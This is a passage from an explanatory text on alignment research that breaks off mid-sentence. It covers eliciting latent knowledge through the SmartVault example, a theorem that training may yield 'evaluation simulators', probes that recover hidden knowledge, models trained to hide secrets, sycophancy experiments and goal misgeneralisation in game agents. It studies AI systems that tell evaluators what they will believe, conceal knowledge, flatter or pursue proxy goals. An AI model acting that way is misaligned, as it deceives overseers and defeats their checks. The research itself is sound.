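*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that they represented their inputs in similar ways but reasoned differently. The paper compares this with mammals, whose early visual systems are much alike but whose systems for planning and decisions vary between species. Training did not always make the models more similar. Untrained models scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable without correction, so the exact numbers deserve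 caution, but they suggest that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design and not from what they learned about the world. The study does not test moral concepts directly, but if models diverge once they go beyond representing their inputs, they may also diverge on concepts that depend on weighing many considerations.

The natural-latents theorem suggests another reason for doubt. Temperature is easy to translate because every region of the gas reveals it. Health in ordinary dogs is a little like this, since you can judge it from the organs or from how well the dog eats, and the two usually agree. The mirrored dog has healthy-looking organs but cannot digest any food, so the two signs disagree. Fairness may lack such agreement even in ordinary cases. When two children inherit a house, an equal split and a larger share for the child who nursed their parents can both seem fair.

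These examples understate the case for convergence, because people often talk about values. A model that predicts human speech well has to predict when people will call something cruel, safe or unfair, and representing those concepts much as people use them would help it do this. Designers could then use the model's concepts to specify goals, at least where people mostly agree. It is a separate question whether a system that has such a concept will also value what it refers to.

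Where people disagree, an accurate model will represent the disagreement. The essay on ontology identification considers whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of someone we should care about a great deal. If we think of minds as made of parts, chimpanzees have some of the parts that people have, including empathy and the ability to plan, but lack others, such as complex language. Two scientists could agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it is a person. An AI with a perfect model of chimpanzees and of both scientists could predict each scientist's answer, but its designers would still have to decide which answer it should use.

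## Getting a system to report what it knows

People agree on what it means for a thief to have taken a diamond, even if they disagree about whether a chimpanzee is a person. An AI could model a burglary accurately and share our concept of a diamond, yet still answer falsely when asked whether the diamond was stolen. A false answer that people believe can score as well as a true one, as with the self-driving car's log.

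*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem. Most of the report concerns an imaginary building called the SmartVault. Flint's argument about automatic matching uses a version of this example, with the same predictor and reporter.

### The vault and its reporter

The SmartVault guards a diamond with a camera and many machines that people do not know how to operate. An AI operates the machines. It considers many action sequences, uses human judgements to rate the video that the predictor forecasts for each, and carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

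One sequence might lock the robber out. Another might let him put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the diamond. If both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, they get the same rating. The predictor has made no error, and it could hardly have predicted the second video correctly without representing the screen in some way.

The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because a capable enough AI might find plans that make every camera show misleading footage, and the owners would then be competing against their own security system.

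A simpler approach would be to ask the reporter, which can read the predictor's internal computations, whether the diamond is still in the room. If the reporter is honest, people can reject the plan that uses the screen even if they don't understand how the trick works.

The developers get easy cases for training by letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious. They reward the reporter when its answers match the labels people give. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can understand.

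### Two reporters with the same score

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor is a *Bayesian network*, a graph whose nodes stand for facts and whose arrows show which facts depend on which others. The predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the video so far, computes the probabilities of the other nodes, and uses these probabilities to predict the rest of the video. They also suppose that people have their own network, with nodes such as "where the diamond is".

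The *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. If the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Human label |
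|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault locks the robber out | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The robber hangs up a crooked photograph and takes the diamond | A photograph with visible edges | No | No | No |
| The robber installs a perfect screen and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes | None in training, but people would say yes |

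The training data contain only cases like the first three rows, where the two reporters give identical answers. In the last row they disagree, even though both use the same predictor and its prediction is correct. A more accurate predictor would not change any entry in the table. If the owners ended up with the human simulator, they would be no safer than before, because it would give a reassuring answer about any plan that fooled them.

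### A thousand labels

So far the labels have all been correct. Suppose instead that people label 1,000 videos and get 20 wrong. In each of the 20, the robber has left a glass copy of the diamond on the pedestal under a yellow lamp, and people always mistake glass for diamond under that lamp. The predictor's internal states distinguish glass from diamond, so the direct translator answers no in all 20 cases and matches 980 of the labels. The human simulator predicts that the labellers will say yes in those cases, gives the same answer, and matches all 1,000.

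A training procedure that selects for the best score will result in the simulator, because the translator is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with an incorrect label. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, the translator would disagree with 2,000 of them.

The errors do damage because they follow a pattern. If a labeller had instead pressed the wrong key 20 times at random, neither reporter could have predicted which videos were mislabelled, and each would have matched about 980 labels.

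Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with imperfect labels. The developers could count an answer as wrong only when people are confident that another answer is clearly better. They could also train an AI critic to point out possible labelling mistakes, for example by drawing attention to the yellow lamp, so that people withdraw doubtful labels. More efficient training would also help. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be tolerable.

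Suppose all this works and people withdraw the 20 bad labels. The translator and the simulator now both match all 980 remaining labels, so the simulator has lost its advantage but the translator hasn't gained one. The reporter that training produces then depends on training's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues consider this dependence a more fundamental obstacle than bad labels.

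Labels from better-informed people would distinguish the translator from some simulators. A trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to fool the other labellers, and then record what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 faults that a human could discover, and she exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three other faults will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer will give the wrong answer.

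A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 faults, will get it right but would still miss a plan that relies on physics no human knows. The developers could use AI assistants to teach people that physics, or try imitative generalisation, a proposed method of searching for the knowledge that would most improve people's predictions. Each step rules out reporters that simulate a less informed person, but not those that simulate whoever now provides the labels, unless that person's understanding matches the predictor's.

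### Two attempts to penalise the simulator

If the scores are equal, the developers could add a penalty for some other feature of the simulator, most obviously its complexity. A human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the video, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary, which can be short if the translator answers a single kind of question.

In an invented example, training minimises the number of labels the reporter gets wrong plus 0.01 for every line of its code. The simulator is 5,000 lines long. The translator is 2,000 lines long if the predictor is fairly simple and 6,000 if it is very detailed.

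| Situation | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Simple predictor, 20 predictable errors in the labels | 0 + 50 = 50 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Very detailed predictor, flawless labels | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 60 = 60 |

In the first row, the penalty selects the translator despite the bad labels, but in the second it selects the simulator even though the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues give the second case as a counterexample. The size of the simulator depends only on how people think, but the size of the translator also depends on the predictor. If the predictor describes a room in terms of rigid bodies, it may be easy to count the people in it. The dictionary gets longer if the predictor uses molecules instead, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. They acknowledge that this series must end, because the complexity of the physical world is limited. Still, a more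 detailed world model can make the penalty larger for the honest reporter than for the simulator.

Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation, in which the video comes last. A translator can answer no as soon as the predictor has represented the robber leaving with the diamond, while a simulator needs the finished video to determine whether anything in it would make people suspicious. The developers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. They could also penalise it for doing a lot of computation of its own, so that it cannot work out the late stages for itself.

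The counterexample involves a cautious robber who first tampers with the camera, so well that nobody will ever notice, and will take the diamond only if he is sure he can do it undetected. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter could save time by answering yes as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so. It would answer earlier than the translator, and would be wrong exactly when the deception is perfect. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty may select it.

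Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about some other penalties. A translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while a simulator has to reason from scratch in the human model. A penalty on computing time alone might therefore favour honesty if the training cases are cleverly chosen. Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many similar situations. They would be suspicious if it mentioned tampering only when people could have seen it, although the reporter might also learn to make its answers look consistent.

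These counterexamples all concern the worst case. In Christiano and colleagues' approach, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any predictor that would defeat it, however unlikely. But the breaker must find a clear failure, in which the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly false and the predictor plainly represents the truth. The researchers chose this strict standard because they fear that a method that works on present systems could fail, with little warning, soon after systems surpass people.

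A counterexample of this kind shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that training is likely to produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that simple training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones, since translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

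### From counterexamples to a theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about training of this kind. Richens and Everitt co-wrote the paper, which uses the same causal influence diagrams as their theorem on robust agents.

The running example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which are *observable* to both the AI and its developers. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so it is *latent* for the developers, and they cannot use it directly to grade the AI's answers. The AI may still be able to infer it from the measurements.

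A variable can also be latent for people who have all the relevant data. For example, a drone might send its operator raw laser scanner output, which the drone's AI can turn into the shapes of nearby objects but the operator cannot read.

The theorem depends on a few definitions:

- An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the variable in question.
- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model and observations. In symbols, *y* is an honest answer about *Y* if *P*A(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ *P*A(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations) for every alternative *ŷ*, where *P*A is the agent's probability.
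- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy is the best possible one on each of them, measured by a given utility.
- A *training strategy* consists of an objective, a way of choosing data and a learning algorithm. The objective can depend only on what the developers observe.

A training strategy solves the problem if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers honestly, including about variables the developers can't observe directly.

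Honest answers can be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake because he lacks information. A referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes also makes an honest mistake, but the cause is his bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an agent has enough information and a good enough world model, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

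This is a point in favour of the structural approach. Developers can often check what is true, even though they cannot look up what an agent believes. If the agent's model is accurate, rewarding true answers amounts to rewarding honest ones, at least where developers can check the answers.

### The lemma and the main result

Where people cannot check what the agent reports, it matters what goal the agent has learned. Friedl and colleagues say that a training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two utility functions, *U* and *Ũ*, if the same policies are best for both on every training distribution. They call *Ũ* *substantially divergent* if there is some distribution shift after which every policy that is best for *Ũ* scores very badly on *U*.

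Their lemma applies to any training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, the strategy may output an agent that pursues *Ũ* after a distribution shift and performs very badly as measured by *U*.

The proof starts with an agent that has a correct model of the environment and pursues *Ũ* as well as possible on all distributions. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for *U*, so training may output this agent. After the shift it still pursues *Ũ* as well as possible, and by the definition of divergence it does very badly on *U*, even though its world model is still correct.

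The main theorem applies the lemma to question answering. Let *D* be the agent's answer, *y*\* the value of the variable that is really most probable given what the agent observes, and *E* the evaluator's best guess. The two goals are then:

*U* = 1 if *D* = *y*\*, and 0 otherwise;

*Ũ* = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise.

If the evaluator never makes a mistake in training, *E* always equals *y*\*, so the training environment is ambiguous between the goal of matching *E* and the goal of matching *y*\*. The two goals diverge if the evaluator makes mistakes on even one distribution outside training. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a human.

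For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or faulty and get every label right. An AI that has learned to predict her verdict will do as well as one that has learned to recognise correct code. The two AIs will differ on code with a fault too subtle for her to find.

A companion theorem deals with bad labels. An evaluator's mistakes are *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. By the theorem, if the mistakes are learnable, every agent that is robustly capable by the training objective is an evaluation simulator. The evaluator's mistakes on the 20 glass copies under the yellow lamp are learnable, which is why the translator fell short of a perfect score. However, real training rarely reaches the best possible score, so a strong enough inductive bias could still favour the translator, as it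 did in the first row of the table on complexity.

Under the main theorem, dishonest reporting is a case of goal misgeneralisation. The intended goal is to answer honestly, and the proxy goal is to agree with the evaluator. Both earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different answers on questions the evaluator gets wrong. The system stays competent even when it reports dishonestly, since predicting what somebody else will believe takes skill.

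This failure is harder to notice than the usual ones. If a robot collects the wrong object, its designers can see that something has gone wrong. An evaluation simulator still gets full marks after the shift, because it gives exactly the answers its evaluators believe are true, so the same evaluators could watch it for years without noticing a failure.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Despite the word "impossibility" in the title, the theorem shows only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, and gives no probability that it will. It also assumes that training is indifferent, formally defined to mean that, "for all the developers know", the algorithm could output either agent. The result therefore depends partly on what developers know. If someone showed that ordinary training reliably favours honest reporters, the theorem would no longer apply.

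Friedl and colleagues do not list the methods that fall outside their result, but the conditions of the theorem suggest several:

- **Feedback based on internal states.** The theorem is about training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. Developers who could read an agent's beliefs from its internal states could reward it for reporting them, and the paper suggests research on this.
- **A known inductive bias.** The penalties on complexity and computing time are meant to make training favour one of two agents that behave alike. They escape the theorem if they can be shown to favour the honest one.
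- **An evaluator who makes no mistakes on any distribution.** Better instruments can help with this. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Galle saw it through a telescope. But developers are unlikely ever to observe everything they want to ask about.
- **A lower standard.** A method that produced an honest agent 99% of the time would be consistent with the theorem, which only excludes certainty.

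None of these methods is sure to work just because the theorem does not rule it out.

Economists can make honesty the best strategy by rewarding it, but developers want a system that answers honestly after training, when no reward follows. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This incentive works because the winner actually receives the object.

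Several of the paper's assumptions make the developers' task easier than it is. The paper assumes that the agent and the developers use the same variables, which sets aside the problem of matching their concepts. It also assumes that the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world, an assumption Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. Dropping these assumptions would hardly help the developers. Other assumptions limit the scope of the result. For instance, questions can only ask for the value of a variable, and the agent has to give its single best guess. The theorem about learnable mistakes inherits the restrictions of Richens and Everitt's 2024 result, but the main theorem does not need them.

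### Early tests on language models

Experiments on language models usually measure how well a method works on average across a particular set of models and questions. The SmartVault counterexamples concern hypothetical systems, so a good experimental result cannot rule them out, and they cannot show that a method fails on the models people use.

The best-known early method is *contrast-consistent search*, which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed in 2022. It looks for truth inside a model without using any human labels, so there is no labeller to simulate. The researchers turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and record the model's internal states as it reads them. They then train a probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, *p*₊ and *p*₋, by minimising

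(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from giving both statements a probability of one half. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites the method's success as one piece of evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

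Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many properties other than truth satisfy the formula. If someone adds the word "banana" to one statement in each pair and "shed" to the other, a probe that outputs 1 for "banana" and 0 for "shed" gets (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0, a perfect score. In their experiments, the method sometimes picked up irrelevant words like these, or the opinion of a character mentioned in the text. The second failure is very like the human simulator. The ambiguity remained without labels because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

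Mallen and colleagues then trained *quirky models* to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise, so the researchers knew what the hidden answer was. A probe trained on internal states from the truthful contexts could often find the right answer in the "Bob" contexts too. The best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap between the truthful and "Bob" contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train it. This is good evidence that a system can represent one answer and give another, and that people can sometimes recover the first. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to make these errors, and a model that acquired a tendency to mislead people in some other way might represent the truth in a way that is harder to recover.

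### Models that keep secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. They built three kinds:

- One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish, but never reveals what the instruction was.
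- The last gives advice suited to a user of one gender, and says it has no information about the user's gender.

The researchers checked that the models used their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as ordinary models that had it in their prompts. The researchers also mixed the training data for the word and gender models with ten times as much unrelated conversation, because narrow training might have left an unusually clear trace in the models' internal states and made the methods that read those states look better than they are.

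A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from the output of an elicitation technique. It had one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction.

Many of the techniques improved the auditor's guesses. The most effective ones used only text and placed the model in an unusual conversational context where its training to conceal did not fully carry over. Techniques that read the model's internal states also helped consistently, but by less. This is surprising if one expects the solution to come from looking inside models, although the two approaches can be combined.

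The results are less informative about the SmartVault. Cywiński and colleagues taught their models to deny particular facts, and a model can deny a fact in one kind of conversation and stop denying it in another. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that people would believe, so an unusual context might get the same answer in different words. The auditor also knew that there was a secret and what kind it was, whereas a vault's owners would know neither.

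### Whether stated beliefs are the ones that guide action

Asking a system what it believes makes sense only if it has something like beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested language models for this by checking whether one hidden number could explain a model's many different answers about the same case. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the larger average result. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases of each kind and asked every model for 16 outputs per case, some probabilities and others decisions or bets.

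They represent the belief as a number *z* between 0 and 1. The probability that the model chooses an action, such as ordering a test for the patient, is given by

logit *P*(action) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The constants α and β are fixed for each kind of decision. They determine how high the belief has to be before the model tends to act, and how sharply its behaviour changes at that point.

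The most capable models' answers to some questions about a patient were a good guide to their answers to others, which suggests that they had a consistent belief about the patient. When Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from one group of these models' outputs and used it to predict another, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. The probabilities that models stated in words were fairly good measures of *z*, especially for capable models. So on ordinary questions, asking a capable model what it thinks is a reasonable way to find out what it will act on.

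However, an evaluation simulator could pass this test. If it based both its statements and its decisions on what a person would conclude, a single number, the person's degree of belief, would predict all of them.

A related test compares an agent's statements with its actions and the facts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another (2026)* starts from a property of rational agents. If an agent acts on the probability it states, then once we know that probability, its action should give us no further information about the true state. In symbols, *a* ⊥ θ | *P*, where *a* is the action, θ the true state and *P* the stated probability.

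Suppose a model reports a 30% risk of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease, so its reports are perfectly calibrated. Suppose it also orders tests for 50 of the patients, and 25 of those are ill, compared with only 5 of the other 50. The model must have chosen whom to test using information that its reports left out, so it cannot have based those choices on a 30% risk for every patient.

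This test could expose a system that acts on knowledge it does not report. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on the beliefs they had inferred and found that the actions of capable models usually carried little extra information about the outcome. Passing is weaker evidence than failing. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* acknowledges that passing does not prove that the reports are truthful. Researchers also need to know the true outcomes to run the test, but in the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues, nobody finds out where the diamond went.

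### Telling the model how good the grader is

Harris and colleagues tried to change how a model generalises from imperfect feedback. In training, each example has a label describing the evaluator. After training, the developers give the model a label describing a better evaluator than any in the training data.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a basic reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for approving it, where *s* measured how easily the evaluator was swayed and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values of *s* were evenly spread, approving a wrong answer earned 1 on average, so the reward would not have favoured honesty over flattery in a model that wasn't given *s*. A model given *s* as a label could learn that flattery earned more than honesty only when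 *s* was above 1.

The researchers then told the trained models that the evaluator could not be swayed at all:

| Training | False-positive rate (approving wrong answers) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages hide a split among the nine training runs with correct labels. In six runs the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as the original model.

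In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. Another language model, closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, scored the responses, and the researchers treat these results as only a rough indication.

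In the addition experiment, the researchers could write accurate labels because they knew the correct answers and had chosen how easily each evaluator would give in. The SmartVault's owners would have to describe an evaluator whom no plan could deceive, without any examples of that evaluator's judgements in the cases where their own were wrong.

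## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

An AI that tells its evaluators whatever they already believe and a game-playing agent that runs past the coin it should collect may both have learned a proxy goal that earned full reward in training. This is easier to study in the game, because anyone can see where the coin is. Researchers have used small agents in games and mazes to find out when training produces a proxy goal, and some have looked inside the agents for traces of what they ignored.

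### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the first experimental demonstrations. By their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy earns little reward after a distribution shift but still acts as though it were pursuing a goal. To make this exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ that it takes through the environment. It may be an *agent*, which pursues some reward function *R*, or a *device*, which follows a fixed rule *d* for reacting to what it observes. The two explanations give the path these probabilities:

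*p*agt(τ) = Σ*R* *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*dev(τ) = Σ*d* *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Here η is the probability of each reward function or rule before anyone sees the path. The policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and *p*agt is larger than *p*dev on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led straight to the place where the goal had been in training, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. When a path mostly wandered at random because the starting point had moved, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for their games the researchers relied on watching what the agents did.

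Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed a definition that covers any learning system. They call a system *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent* with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation then requires three things in the new setting:

- The system is capable of achieving the intended goal.
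- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal. Suppose a coin lies on a ledge that an agent has never learned to reach, and the agent runs skilfully to the end of the level without the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation under their definition, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure unless a little tuning would get the agent onto the ledge.

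Neither definition mentions a world model, but Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function.

### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still got past the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

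The training levels varied a great deal in layout, but the coin was always next to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000), the agents missed it much less often, and larger shares reduced these misses further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that agents trained with the coin at random positions in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in a level.

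In a maze game, the agent is a mouse and the reward is cheese. Mice that had always found the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese at random positions in a square region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. Mice trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

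In another version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. After training, the researchers offered the agent a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the line to get there. If the designers had wanted it to collect lines, this was goal misgeneralisation, but the reward in training was equally compatible with collecting yellow things.

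The last game has keys and chests. Each key opens one chest, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did well to collect every key. Langosco and colleagues then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Collecting a key never earned reward by itself, so the proxy and the intended goal did not match perfectly even in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the proxy partly because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests.

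### Following a partner and collecting shields

Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world full of obstacles. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between runs, and it gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order and then disappeared partway through the run. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order, although following itself earned no reward.

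Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order and never left. The agent kept following it, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than a random policy. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it only got stuck near the top of the map. As in the example of the fork with a coin and a wall, the agent did more harm when it competently pursued the wrong goal than when it failed to act competently.

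Nobody had designed this agent to misgeneralise, so it is better evidence than CoinRun that proxy goals can arise by accident. It was also trained to predict where its partner was relative to itself, so it probably had a good model of the partner's movements, but it had no reason to stop following when the partner was wrong. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

In a second case, the agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1. Colliding with a monster gives a reward of -1 unless the agent has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

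Shah and colleagues trained agents on runs of 25 steps and tested them on runs of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, but later in the longer runs the agents had often destroyed them all. The agents kept collecting shields anyway and got fewer apples than agents trained on runs of 200 steps. Training on runs of 100 steps was enough to remove the problem.

The agent's own success causes the distribution shift in this game. The rules are the same at step 150 as at step 15, so a model that correctly described how monsters, shields and apples behave in the first 25 steps would remain correct afterwards. An agent that used this model to plan how to get apples and avoid collisions would predict that shields are useless without monsters, and would switch to apples. But an agent that had come to value shields for their own sake could use the same model to find more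 shields.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

### A training objective that rules out the failure

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a few well-chosen levels are always enough, as the 2% in CoinRun might suggest. It divides a game's levels into two kinds. On a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. On a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true score by more than an amount *C*. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels.

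Standard training optimises the average score (from 0 to 1) over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it gets only to within some small distance ε of the best average. The first theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, a policy can meet this standard and still pursue the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where it falls short on the true goal by more than β*C*.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the other mazes, which lowers its average by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce this mouse. The mouse could score almost nothing in a deployment where the cheese is never in the corner.

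The other objective is *minimax regret*. An adversary chooses the levels on which the policy has the highest regret, and training tries to make even that regret small:

minimise over π: max over Λ of *G*(π; Λ),

where π is the policy, Λ is a mix of levels and *G* is the average regret measured by the true goal. The second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best possible true score in deployment. The reason is simple if, as the main theorem assumes, the policy can observe the whole level. Some policy is then best on every level and has no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that standard has an average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it meets in deployment.

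When α is zero, standard training is subject to the goal-environment ambiguity described in Friedl and colleagues' lemma. Minimax regret avoids this because the adversary can choose levels that were not in the original training mix.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three small grid worlds. They first used domain randomisation, the standard method, which draws training levels from a fixed mix:

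| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese that is usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Find cheese that is usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

Two of these tasks needed about five times the share of unusual training cases that had been enough in CoinRun. Because the required share varies so much between tasks, developers could not assume that a few such cases in a large training set would correct a proxy goal.

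The researchers then used two methods that approximate minimax regret. One keeps a collection of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and returns to them for further training. The other also makes small random changes to these levels to create similar ones. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of these methods worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mix, whereas domain randomisation failed. The best version worked on all three tasks even at 0.001%.

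In that version, a separate program calculated the best possible score for each level, which real training would lack. Without that program, the methods had to estimate regret from the best score the agent had ever achieved on a level. This worked badly in the task with keys and chests. Agents rarely got a high score by chance when there were few chests, so the adversary's estimates wrongly showed little room for improvement on these levels. One of the regret-based methods did worse than domain randomisation as a result.

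Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once developers find levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, they can train on them, and that the reward is correct there. These assumptions are reasonable for a game in which a mouse looks for cheese. For a self-driving car, the adversary would need to create situations in which passengers are in danger but do not complain, and the reward would have to penalise the danger. If the developers rated each trip by its complaints, the adversary would find no regret in those situations.

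A good world model could still help, because the adversary could use it to generate the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention learned world models as one possible source of training situations. But the information about which goal is right would have to come from the reward.

### Preferences left over from earlier training

Developers usually train modern AI systems in several stages with different objectives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how earlier stages affect an agent's later goals. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in random mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in the mazes and recorded which one each agent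 reached first. They tested every agent on 276 pairs, with 100 runs for each pair.

Nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score *V* for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability of choosing object A over object B is then

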